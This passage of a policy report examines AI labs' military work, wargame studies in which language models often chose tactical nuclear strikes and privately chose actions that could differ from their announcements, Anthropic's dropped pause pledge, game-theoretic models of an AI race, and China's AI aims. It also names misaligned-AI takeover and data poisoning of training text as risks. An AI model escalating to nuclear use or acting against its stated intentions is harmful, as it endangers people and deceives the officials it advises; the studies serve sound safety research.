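Karnofsky writes that if the best-resourced states made stealing model weights a top priority, stopping them would require extreme measures that seem incompatible with developing AI quickly. A lab that put the duty to lead first might therefore turn down the strongest protection even if the government offered it, though it would also lose its lead if its model were stolen. Karnofsky also worries that Anthropic's focus on weights drew attention away from many small improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

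### How models behave in simulated crises

CAISI and the NNSA mostly examine what a model could help someone do. A general or diplomat who uses a model for advice also needs to know what it tends to recommend. Rivera and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having language models run invented countries in a wargame. Most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The labs have since replaced those models, but two studies from 2026 found related problems in newer ones.

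The larger study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and Scale AI, which supplies the military. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Half are crises in which a nuclear-armed state must choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country made the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, shuffling the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

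In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Google's Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three chose them more often when the prompt said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

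The test has no correct answers, and Jensen and colleagues accept that giving different countries different advice may make sense. The models' inconsistency on repeated prompts is harder to defend. A model chose the same option all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Part of this comes from a setting that adds randomness to a model's answers, which the researchers left at a common value. But an official who asked once could not know whether the model would say the same thing a minute later.

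In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in longer games. The models led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

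Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. These figures rest on little data, because each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of its games against itself, and 17 percent is one game in six. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

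Payne's rates look far higher than those of Jensen and colleagues, partly because his models had many more chances to use the weapons. His games averaged about 16 turns. If a model had a 1.9 percent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, independently of the others, its chance of doing so at least once would be

1 − 0.981¹⁶ ≈ 0.26

That would be about a quarter of games, still well below what Payne found. The remaining difference may come partly from testing different models, but probably also from the length of the contest and an opponent who is also escalating. A model could therefore look cautious when an official asks it a single question and become much more aggressive during a crisis that lasts for days.

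Neither study shows what would happen in a real crisis, where people would decide whether to take a model's advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne's models may also have taken more risks because they were playing a game that somebody had to win. Still, the results are a good reason to test a model on the specific military task it will do, because safety tests designed for ordinary chatbot users could miss this behavior.

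Defense expertise improved the larger study. Specialists in international security wrote the scenarios, and military officers working at a research institution reviewed some of them. Jensen and colleagues published the scenarios, prompts and answers, so labs without defense customers can use them too.

### Secrecy and models that refuse less

Most research on military models can't be this open. Karnofsky describes how openness helps keep safeguards in place. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on its protections against people using Claude to make chemical and biological weapons. Afterwards, when staff discussed changing the filters or exempting a customer from them, someone would often point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update. The prospect of embarrassment is a weaker check when the customer is an intelligence agency, because the company can't publicly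 explain a change it made for a secret purpose.

Anthropic may be right that its Claude Gov models for government refuse less often without having skipped any safety tests, but outside researchers can't use the models to check this or to learn what else changed. Outsiders can't check CAISI's evaluations either, because NIST announced how many there were without naming the models or describing the results. If evaluators find a weakness that several labs share, outside researchers may never hear about it.

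Some of this secrecy is necessary. If the NNSA published its list of warning signs, people could use it to avoid detection. Anthropic's latest policy partly addresses the problem for its own models. The company will publish a risk report every three to six months covering all of them, including those it uses only internally. In some circumstances, independent reviewers will read a version with few or no redactions. If these reports and reviews cover Claude Gov properly, someone outside the company and the government will be able to judge whether the changes were safe.

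It is unclear how much danger comes from fewer refusals. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, ordinary models hardly ever refused, so a government version would have few refusals to remove. GLM, which failed to answer more often than any other model, refused only five times in more than 47,000 attempts. But the task was to choose from a list of policies, which gives a model little reason to refuse. Models might refuse much more often if asked to select targets for an attack.

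Officials also object to refusals they can't predict. One senior official complained that the Pentagon couldn't work with a supplier whose model might "unexpectedly block certain applications", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The lab and the agency could agree in advance on what the model will refuse, then test whether it behaves that way, which would be safer than simply making the model more compliant.

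### Early deployment, dependence and departures

Military customers may press a lab to deploy its models before they are reliable enough. The best evidence is that the Pentagon insisted on being allowed all lawful uses of Claude, even though Anthropic warned that the model wasn't ready for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for that use, but this doesn't show that it planned to put Claude in such a weapon before testing it.

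Khlaaf, who criticized OpenAI's policy change in 2024, made a broader case against military use that year with colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group. Their paper, *Mind the Gap*, argues that commercial models give adversaries new ways to attack the military systems that contain them, and that armed forces may need to keep their AI separate from such models. One reason is that labs train their models partly on text from the open internet, where an adversary could plant misleading material. The paper bases this on how the models are built and doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed. If the argument is right, a lab could supply its safest commercial model and still make the military less secure.

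Military use can also keep a developer from learning about its model's mistakes. A lab can often study ordinary customers' complaints and records of use. Fortune (2026) cited reports that the Pentagon had used Claude, through Palantir, in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Anthropic afterwards asked Palantir how the military had used Claude, and Palantir told the Pentagon about the inquiry. If this account is right, Anthropic knew the most about Claude's weaknesses but had to ask a contractor how it had been used. The Pentagon may have its own records, but they can't help Anthropic correct Claude's faults unless someone shares what they show.

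Financial dependence on the military is a less convincing danger, since the Pentagon had committed so little money to Anthropic. The government's power to scare off other customers was a much bigger threat, yet Anthropic kept its two limits. But the Pentagon could also choose suppliers that objected less, as it did with xAI. Over time, such choices could give the most military work to the least cautious labs, even if no lab became less cautious.

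There is little evidence that defense work drives cautious people out of the labs. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have objected to it, but staff can object without resigning, and those who resign may have several reasons. Better evidence would show who left, why, and whether their safety teams became weaker. If many cautious people did leave, a lab would lose some of the people most likely to object to an unsafe release. A lab that refused all defense work might also lose people who had joined to help their country.

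### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed a central promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for preventing catastrophes. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum the same day, and the government blacklisted the company three days later. Some people connected the policy change to the government's pressure. The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* placed the change "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign".

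Under the September 2023 policy, if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards in place. If it couldn't provide them, it was supposed to stop training more powerful models. The new version doesn't make that promise. It includes the regular risk reports and public safety goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

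Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer laboratory trials hadn't shown that the risk was high. Second, it said the government had moved slowly on safety and now prioritized competitiveness and growth. Third, it said one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that the old policy required for more capable models, citing RAND's findings on model weights as an example.

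Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Karnofsky thought the pledge was also distorting Anthropic's judgment. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

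None of these reasons involves the Pentagon's demands, and the timeline makes a direct connection unlikely. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year. That means he started around early 2025, before Anthropic had its Pentagon agreement and well before the two sides argued over its terms. Anthropic also published its first risk report and a detailed list of safety goals with the new policy, and it could hardly have written both in response to a meeting that day.

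The change also gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. Hegseth objected to limits on military use, and the promise to stop training dangerous models wasn't one of them. If Anthropic had wanted to appease him, it probably wouldn't have refused his demand to lift those limits two days later.

CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), an early version of a CNN article, said it wasn't clear whether the change was related to Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. An updated version by Duffy and Eadicicco, under the same title, cited an unnamed source who said the two were unrelated. The source may have had an interest in saying so, and Karnofsky was defending his own work, but no public evidence contradicts either of them.

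The closeness of the dates is only weak evidence that the dispute caused the policy change. The dispute lasted for months, so a change at almost any point that winter would have seemed to follow from it. Anthropic also revises the policy often, and says it issued three more versions by the end of May. Still, the Pentagon had been threatening to cut the company off since at least mid-February, so the dispute might have affected when Anthropic's leaders approved the change. Internal messages or board minutes could settle this, but none are public.

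Commercial competition is a better explanation. AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* described the change as part of a trend of frontier labs weakening their commitments as their potential profits grow. It noted that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had a robust commitment against releasing models it judged highly dangerous. Neither lab was in a public fight with the Pentagon at the time.

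Whether the change made Anthropic less safe is a separate question. Karnofsky argues that nobody should have read the pledge as a promise to pause while others carried on, though he accepts that Anthropic gave that impression. Some commenters on his post were angry about this. One recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said the policy was binding, and another said people had based career decisions on it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of that.

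His strongest argument against the old pledge is that it gave staff a reason to underestimate dangers. But without the pledge, Anthropic's leaders have to decide whether to stop while competitors are catching up and the company is preparing to sell shares, and no rule requires them to explain a decision to continue. The risk reports partly make up for this, since Anthropic has promised to use them to justify going ahead with any high-risk model.

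The government's one plausible connection to the change is its failure to help Anthropic secure its models. Karnofsky understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its more capable future models from state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought they might build such models within two years. He saw no realistic way to provide that protection in time without slowing down drastically. The national security agencies had cleared Anthropic to handle government secrets, but the company still didn't expect to be able to protect its own models from these attackers. Help from the agencies might have made the requirement easier to meet, though perhaps not soon enough.

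## Does racing a rival state make an AI disaster more likely?

Racing can make a disaster more likely, because each side may skip safety work to avoid falling behind. But a country that is far ahead has more time for safety work than one with a narrow lead. Aschenbrenner makes this second point in *The Free World Must Prevail*, arguing that a two-year lead would give the United States a margin for making superintelligence safe and a two-month lead would give it none.

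Aschenbrenner takes the danger seriously. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) describes controlling AI much smarter than people as an unsolved problem, but one that researchers can solve. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his advice that the leader should, if necessary, "cash in" parts of its lead to do extra work on alignment.

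If he is right, a lab that fulfils its duty to lead also makes AI safer. But trying to get ahead may change how the rival behaves.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so taking fewer precautions raises it. The team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

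Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by an amount *L* and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team has to choose a safety level below *s* − *L*. The second team therefore compares two payoffs:

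- If it overtakes the leader, it succeeds with a probability just under *s* − *L*, so its payoff is just under *s* − *L*.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the second team values that success at 1 − *e*. Its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).

It will overtake if *s* − *L* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *L*/*e*. A leader that chose a safety level above *L*/*e* would therefore lose its place. It has no reason to choose a lower one, because it wins anyway. So:

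leader's safety = *L*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so a disaster is as likely as a success. The second team's payoffs show why the leader can't be more careful:

| Leader's safety | Second team's payoff if it overtakes (just under) | Second team's payoff if the leader wins |
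|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

When the leader's safety is above 0.5, the second team does better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. The leader then has to cut its precautions too, until the second team would no longer gain by overtaking.

Doubling the lead to 0.4 would let the leader be completely safe. Doubling enmity to 0.8 instead would reduce the leader's safety to 0.25. If both doubled, safety would stay at 0.5. In this model, a policy makes a disaster less likely only if it increases the lead proportionally more than it increases enmity.

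The argument that AI labs have a duty to serve the democratic state may persuade talented engineers to join the American effort and help labs get the power plants and chips they need. But when American executives and officials describe AI as a weapon that will decide which political system survives, their Chinese counterparts have more reason to fear an American victory. Nobody has measured either effect, so it is unclear whether the argument makes the leader in the race safer.

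Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity, but only the second team's enmity appears in the derivation. If the United States is ahead, the enmity that matters is how bad China's leaders think an American victory would be. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI should make them fear it less, while his hope of weakening autocracies from the inside should make them fear it more. The leading state can therefore make itself safer by credibly assuring its rival about how it would use its victory, even if its lead doesn't grow.

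### Is two years enough?

The model measures a lead by how many precautions the rival would have to skip to catch up. To convert this into months, suppose full precautions would delay a team by a year, and skipping half would save half a year. A lead of two months is then 2/12, or about 0.17. With that lead and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety would be about 0.42. With a lead of two years, the leader could be completely safe however much the rival feared the leader's victory, because the rival couldn't catch up even by skipping every precaution.

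This supports Aschenbrenner's claim. But if full precautions would take ten years, a two-year lead is only 0.2 of the time needed, and the leader's safety falls back to 0.5 at the same level of enmity. His claim therefore depends on how long it takes to make superintelligence safe, which nobody knows.

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can also increase the risk of disaster in the model, because teams that know they are nearly level have the strongest reason to cut precautions. Suppose there are two teams, each with a capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both teams know all the capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give an average risk of disaster of 67 percent when enmity is 1 and 42 percent when it is 0.5. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, the risks fall to 50 percent and zero, respectively.

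So public warnings about a shrinking lead, such as Lehane's in 2025, could be harmful even when they are true. But keeping capabilities secret has a drawback that the formulas don't include. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust the teams would need to reach an agreement.

### Limits of the model

In the derivation, the two teams know each other's capabilities exactly, but real governments rely on intelligence reports that may be wrong. A leading state that wrongly believed its rival was close behind would cut precautions unnecessarily.

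The teams in the model can't spy on, sabotage or go to war with each other. If a rival could steal the leader's AI system, it could catch up without skipping any precautions. The leader would then have less time for safety work than it appeared to have.

In the model, safety always slows a team down. A commenter discussing the paper on LessWrong's *AI arms race* page suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety to make AI work well in the real world. Another suggestion there was to add a government regulator. Either change would probably make the race less dangerous. But the model stops when the first AI succeeds, so it leaves out the risk that a later, more powerful system could go wrong.

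In the model, the leader also uses all of its lead for safety, whereas a real leader might be tempted to press on. This assumption favors Aschenbrenner's argument on this point. The model's numbers show how a lead and enmity work against each other, but they don't estimate the chance of a real disaster.

### Would both sides be better off if neither raced?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team is racing. Whether a country should race at all depends on what it expects its rival to do and how much it values each outcome.

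Many arguments for racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate this with payoffs for two unnamed competitors. If these are the United States and China, the payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first in each pair:

| | China holds back | China races |
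|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back wouldn't help by itself, since each side would gain by breaking it.

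In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the AI contest is closer to this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the best choice depends on how likely the other side is to hold back. If *p* is the probability that China does so, the average American payoffs are:

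- holding back: 5*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 5*p*
- racing: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

Holding back is better when 5*p* > 1 + 2*p*, that is, when *p* is above 1/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation would require a probability above 2, which is impossible.

The one-third threshold shouldn't be taken literally, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend only the order of the payoffs. Suppose an American official thinks that holding back while China raced would lead to permanent foreign domination, and gives this outcome −10 instead of 0. The order is unchanged, so this is still a trust dilemma, but now holding back is better only if *p* is above 11/13, or about 85 percent. The official could agree that this is a trust dilemma and still race.

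The result also changes if a race between the two countries would be worse for each than falling behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this possibility because human extinction might be worse than domination by a rival. If the other payoffs stayed in the same order, each country would then do better to hold back, no matter what the other did. Tegmark implies something like this when he describes a suicide race.

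The payoffs may also change as the technology improves. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) argued that governments could cooperate fairly easily while AGI seemed distant, but would face a prisoner's dilemma once they believed a huge engineering project could produce it within a few years. Levin and Maas were reassured that no AI lab had then secured even several billion dollars a year, but companies are now spending hundreds of billions, so that reassurance no longer holds. An agreement that both governments find easy to keep today might not last.

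### Why critics think racing is self-defeating

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against racing in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They start from the racers' premise that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has a reason to attack before the leader finishes, and the developers have a reason to loosen their controls. Even a successful project could give someone in the winning country enough power to end democracy there.

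Supporters of a race can't answer this by saying that critics underestimate the technology, because each of these dangers grows as the technology becomes more powerful. They can still argue that an authoritarian victory would be worse, but they have to compare that outcome with the dangers of an American victory as well as the benefits.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma in three steps. First, they lower the value of both countries racing from 2 to 1, because a race would make several kinds of catastrophe more likely. These include a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, a preventive war, a series of disruptions from which societies can't recover, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. Alignment would directly prevent only the takeover. Preventing the others also requires laws,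 treaties and changes to institutions, which governments can't easily speed up.

Racing would also make some safety research less useful. Testing a model for dangerous behavior does little good if the lab feels unable to stop when the results are bad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if a race doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next.

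Second, they reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. A lead of one generation might not be enough if domination required fifteen. A rival that fell behind could steal the leader's model, train its own on the leader's outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centers.

After these two steps, racing still gives the same payoff as holding back if the other side holds back, and a better one if the other side races. In the crucial third step, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of both sides holding back from 3 to 5, because working together would further reduce the risks.

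This is plausible if holding back includes inspections and joint safety research, but less so if each country merely slows down and suspects the other of continuing in secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that rivals cooperated during the Cold War, but they don't estimate how likely the United States and China are to cooperate on AI. Someone who expects little cooperation can accept their first two steps and reasonably reject the third.

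Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of a race into three: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of AI. The first danger is easy to overlook. If the United States persuades China to race, it creates a competitor that might win.

They think a race could lead to war partly because a government can count its rival's missiles but can't easily tell how good the rival's AI is, or whether the rival has already broken into the government's military systems. Two countries could therefore enter a war that each expected to win. An AI race might also encourage governments, especially those falling behind, to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent for this with its "dead hand" system.

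Rendall and colleagues also give reasons why a preventive war might not happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Leaders would be more likely to risk war if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. On this view, the danger of war would be greatest late in the race, when the country in the lead most needed time to make its AI safe.

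On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. This suggests that many experts take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how much a race would add to it. The claim that racing makes developers less careful is sensible, but it rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, like that of Armstrong and colleagues, and nobody knows how large the effect would be.

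### Replies from those who would race

Supporters of racing can argue that China will race whatever the United States does. In that case, most of the danger already exists, and American restraint would mainly make a Chinese victory more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no country is certain to race, and that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely. They don't say what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race.

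If they are right about that second point, holding back becomes more attractive. Suppose American racing would make China certain to race. In their trust dilemma, racing would then give the United States 1, while holding back would still give it 5*p*. Holding back would be better if there was more than a 20 percent chance that China would hold back too, instead of 33 percent. But for the official who gives falling behind a value of −10, the threshold would still be about 73 percent, so that official would need good evidence about China's intentions before agreeing to hold back.

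A different reply is that safety researchers need advanced models to study, as Amodei argued about the weak models of 2023. Better models may also do some of the research themselves, so slowing down would delay some safety work. This is a good reason to build more capable models before trying to solve every problem, but it doesn't justify replacing each model before anyone has had time to study it, which a race pressures developers to do.

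Supporters of racing also worry that a lead of a few months might become permanent once AI systems rapidly build better ones, as Amodei suggested in 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would dominate the others. Their answer is strong if alignment is hard, but if alignment is easy, a small lead could be decisive and the fear of coming second justified.

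The benefits of AI are a weaker reason to race. AGI might cure diseases and make people richer, so more people could die if it is delayed. But people would receive most of these benefits whichever democracy built it, or if rival states built it together. The harm from delay is a reason not to slow down for too long, but it doesn't show that the United States needs to beat China.

Aschenbrenner also claims that a lead would allow time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the United States would want an international safety regime, whereas the Trump administration has pursued global dominance in AI and shown little concern about alignment. The White House Accord is some evidence of concern, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down. Aschenbrenner's argument would be more convincing if a lab or government had said in advance how large a lead it needed and what it would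 do with the extra time.

### Making it safer to hold back

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to prevent a race through the threat of mutually assured AI malfunction. Rivals would start with covert sabotage or open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centers only as a last resort. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the three compare a race between several powers to "global Russian roulette". They worry that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

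The main criticism is that these threats could start a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect labs to become better protected against hackers, partly by using AI to fix weaknesses in their software. They also note that cyberattacks have rarely caused very serious damage, even during wars. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, a state could carry out its threat only with something like missiles. It might then attack a nuclear-armed rival because it wrongly believed the rival was training a dangerous model in a particular data center.

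Sabotage would also become less effective as better algorithms and chips let developers train powerful models without huge data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still take the proposal seriously, because a few years' delay could be valuable and they can't say whether a race or a system of threats would be more likely to cause a nuclear war. But the proposal is riskiest if its milder threats fail, so it would be a poor substitute for an agreement that the two countries could verify.

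Such an agreement would need verification, to give each side evidence that the other is holding back, and enforcement, to make cheating less attractive. If economic sanctions cut the payoff for racing alone in the original prisoner's dilemma from 4 to 2.5, below the 3 that each country gets if both hold back, the situation would become a trust dilemma. But each country would still need to be more than 80 percent sure that the other was complying, and sanctions alone wouldn't give them that confidence.

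Governments are reluctant to accept inspections because inspectors might learn their secrets. For now, the large computing clusters used to train frontier models are relatively easy to monitor. Monitoring will become harder if developers learn to train such models with less computing power, so an agreement would be easier to verify if the countries made it soon.

Sharing safety research requires much less trust. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits when its rival loses control of AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States didn't have to trust Soviet leaders to benefit from sharing this information.

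A lab that accepts a duty to lead could do something similar by publishing its methods for testing models or detecting deception. Some alignment methods also make models more useful to customers and armies, so publishing them could help a rival catch up. The lab would have to decide whether the gain in safety was worth losing part of its lead.

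## Is China racing to build AGI?

Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and their government supports the industry with money, chips and data. But the government's published plans are mostly about spreading AI through the economy, and there is no public sign of a state program to build AGI first. The duty to lead applies only if a rival would otherwise build AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the existence of such a rival as one of four assumptions behind the case for racing, and they doubt that a race has begun.

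On a strict definition, a country is racing if it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly to build AGI before anyone else. A government could therefore subsidize chips, steal trade secrets and want a world-class AI industry without racing to AGI.

### What Chinese companies are aiming for

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's destination was AGI. He said its problem was the American ban on advanced chips, never money. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main goal, and that September he called it a step toward superintelligence. Alibaba also announced it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

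American executives make similar statements, which help attract researchers and investors. Alibaba's heavy spending makes Wu's statement more credible, although ordinary cloud customers will use much of what the company builds.

These companies matter even if the Chinese government has no AGI project. The United States doesn't have one either, and an American company might still build AGI. If a Chinese company built it, the Communist Party could probably take control of it more easily than Washington could if an American company built it. The lack of a known state program is therefore only somewhat reassuring.

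### Government plans

In 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, planned to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Altman cited the 2030 ambition in his op-ed as a sign of the danger. In December 2026 the industry ministry said the core industry was already worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan ($179 billion), according to a Bulgarian news report, 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай* (2026). If the two figures are comparable, China met that part of the plan four years early without building AGI.

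The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is also mainly about adoption. It calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The ministry's December figures measured the same kind of progress. 24 Chasa reported that more than 30 percent of large industrial companies were using AI and that the national data agency had helped 106 industry groups assemble training data.

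In a New York Times essay that August, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Selina Xu, who studies Chinese technology, argued that American companies had become fixated on AGI while Chinese ones concentrated on putting existing AI to use. Their account fits the official targets better than the idea of a crash program does, because a government that expected a decisive weapon within two years would be unlikely to measure its progress by how many factories used AI.

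Other evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to guard against its risks. Translators often render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a term that would cover an ordinary chatbot. The Beijing city government has backed an institute devoted to the subject since 2020.

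William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think Americans overlook some of this work because they expect AGI to come from large language models. Their 2025 report on the city of Wuhan describes researchers there who hope AI will become more general by learning from the physical and social world. If those researchers are right, putting AI into factories and streets could be a route to AGI as well as an alternative to it. The industry ministry's plans for research on brain-inspired AI and on world models, which predict how an environment will change, could be a sign that the government is pursuing this route, or just that it funds many kinds of science.

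### Money, chips and spying

The Chinese state is trying to catch up in chips. In 2024 it set up the third round of its national semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan, then about $47.5 billion. In early 2025 it added a 60 billion yuan fund for AI. The whole chip fund, which will be invested over many years, is less than 7 percent of the $725 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. Chinese companies and local governments spend a good deal on top of this, so these figures don't compare the two countries' total spending.

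Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Chinese companies have ordered few Nvidia H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under an American license. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, where he thought it was "probably many years behind."

If he is right about the reason, the weak orders are evidence against a race. A government racing to build AGI would want every good chip it could get, whoever made it. China seems to be accepting slower progress now to avoid depending on an American supplier later. That would make sense if it were planning for a long industrial contest, or if it expected Washington to cut off the supply anyway.

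Chinese companies can also use chips they don't own. They had been able to rent advanced chips in data centers abroad before the US Commerce Department restricted that access on November 16, 2026. It is hard to estimate from sales figures how much computing power they got this way, so the limits on China's computing power may have been looser than they appeared from the export rules.

The espionage cases show that people have stolen American AI technology for use in China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers while starting a technology company in China. Jurors had to find that he intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but they did not have to find that the government had directed it.

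There is much less evidence for a more sensational allegation. In November the New York Times reported that American security services suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

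Even the proven cases of theft are better evidence that China wants to catch up than that it is racing to build AGI, because a country that wanted only better factories would also benefit from Google's chip designs. The motive hardly matters to a lab deciding how to protect its models, since the theft does the same damage.

### How large is the American lead?

Researchers usually measure the lead by how long a follower takes to match a score the leader has already reached. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. In May it put open models about four months behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute found in July that two leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

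| Lead | Length | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | 7 months on average | Chinese and American models since 2023 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | About 4 months | Open and closed models, whatever their country |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Two Chinese open models and the frontier, on cyber tasks only |
| Aschenbrenner's short lead | 2 months | A hypothetical race to superintelligence |
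| Aschenbrenner's long lead | 24 months | The same race |

The two more recent measurements are two to three and a half times Aschenbrenner's short lead, but at most 30 percent of his long one. If the United States reached AGI with either lead over China, it would have little time to spare for safety work.

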